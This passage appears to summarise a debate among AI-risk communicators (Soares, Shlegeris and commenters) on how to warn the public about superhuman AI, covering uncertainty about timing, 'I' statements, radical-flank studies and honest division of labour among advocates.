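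Some campaigners want speakers to emphasise their uncertainty, especially about dates. Others reply that governments rarely act urgently on a warning full of qualifications, and that many people hear "a 10% chance" as permission to ignore the problem. A speaker can address both concerns by being confident about the danger and uncertain about the timing. She might say that companies don't know how to control a superhuman system, that this makes it reckless to build one, and that she has no idea whether anyone will build one in three years or in thirty.

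### Saying which parts are not obvious

Soares advises people to present their concerns as obvious and sensible. Shlegeris agreed that a speaker shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks she is stupid, or doesn't realise how many people disagree. She may also feel unable to say, "Actually, that isn't obvious to me. Why do you think so?" He said he had made this mistake himself in a talk. He had hoped the audience would challenge him, but hadn't made that clear, and someone wrote a critical blog post about it.

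Shlegeris suggests speaking differently depending on whether the audience already agrees with a statement, already disagrees, has heard of it and feels unsure, or has never thought about it. People will accept some statements in the last group as soon as they consider them, but will have no opinion on others. A speaker can state all of her concerns plainly while showing which ones she expects to need an argument. Shlegeris, for example, treats "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

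Soares largely accepted this. He said he didn't want anyone to pretend to find something obvious or to talk down to people. He objected to experts who argue among themselves over whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and then sound unsure when an official asks if there is a problem. He thinks they should start with what they agree on, which is that it is reckless for companies to try to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

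Shlegeris doubted that these arguments among experts explain why people sound hesitant. Another commenter, closer to the 25% end, said he couldn't honestly tell people that AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. He compared this to Iranians who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without agreeing on what should replace it. So experts who agree that the situation is reckless may still have good reasons to sound different when they discuss what to do.

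Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courageous statements mostly began with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while his examples of cowardly ones included "we can all agree". An "I" statement tells the listener what the speaker thinks and leaves her free to disagree, whereas "we can all agree" assumes she already agrees. No experiment seems to have compared the two on AI risk, but a speaker loses nothing by trying an "I" statement, such as "I think this could kill everyone. You probably find that hard to believe, and the part most people doubt is why a machine would want anything. Can I explain that part?"

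### Whether strong claims help moderate ones

Speakers don't all have to use the same approach. MIRI says it chose a candid one partly because other groups were already working on compromise and coalition-building. Social scientists call the effect of a movement's more extreme members on its moderate ones the radical-flank effect. It could help the moderates by making them seem reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by making the whole movement seem unreasonable.

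In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. When the other group was radical, the moderate group seemed less radical by contrast and people supported it more, although its description hadn't changed.

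The benefit came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. MIRI has extreme demands but uses ordinary tactics, such as publishing books and giving interviews, so the experiments give little reason to expect that its bluntness will make people more willing to accept a moderate claim. They also give little reason to expect harm.

A later study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This study also concerned disruptive tactics, and because it did not use random assignment, something else could explain the link.

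We have only competing impressions of whether blunt warnings about AI risk help or backfire. thezvi believes that the 2023 pause letter hurt even people who hadn't signed it. Soares believes that blunt speakers did much to make the subject respectable among American politicians. Shlegeris credits that change almost entirely to AI systems becoming more capable. Soares answers that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, though AI had already improved a great deal by then.

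The contrast may also help moderates at the radicals' expense. Leahy and Alfour complain that Dario Amodei used Anthropic's safety policy to portray a moratorium as the far end of an already extreme position. They also complain that another group described such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. If listeners tend to prefer the middle option, a campaigner who calls for a moratorium may win support for safety policies she considers inadequate.

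A division of labour is honest only if each speaker believes what she says. A researcher who thinks a moratorium would do more harm than good can argue for testing and leave the blunter message to MIRI. But if a researcher privately agrees with MIRI and poses as a moderate because someone has to fill that role, her listeners will reasonably feel misled when they find out.
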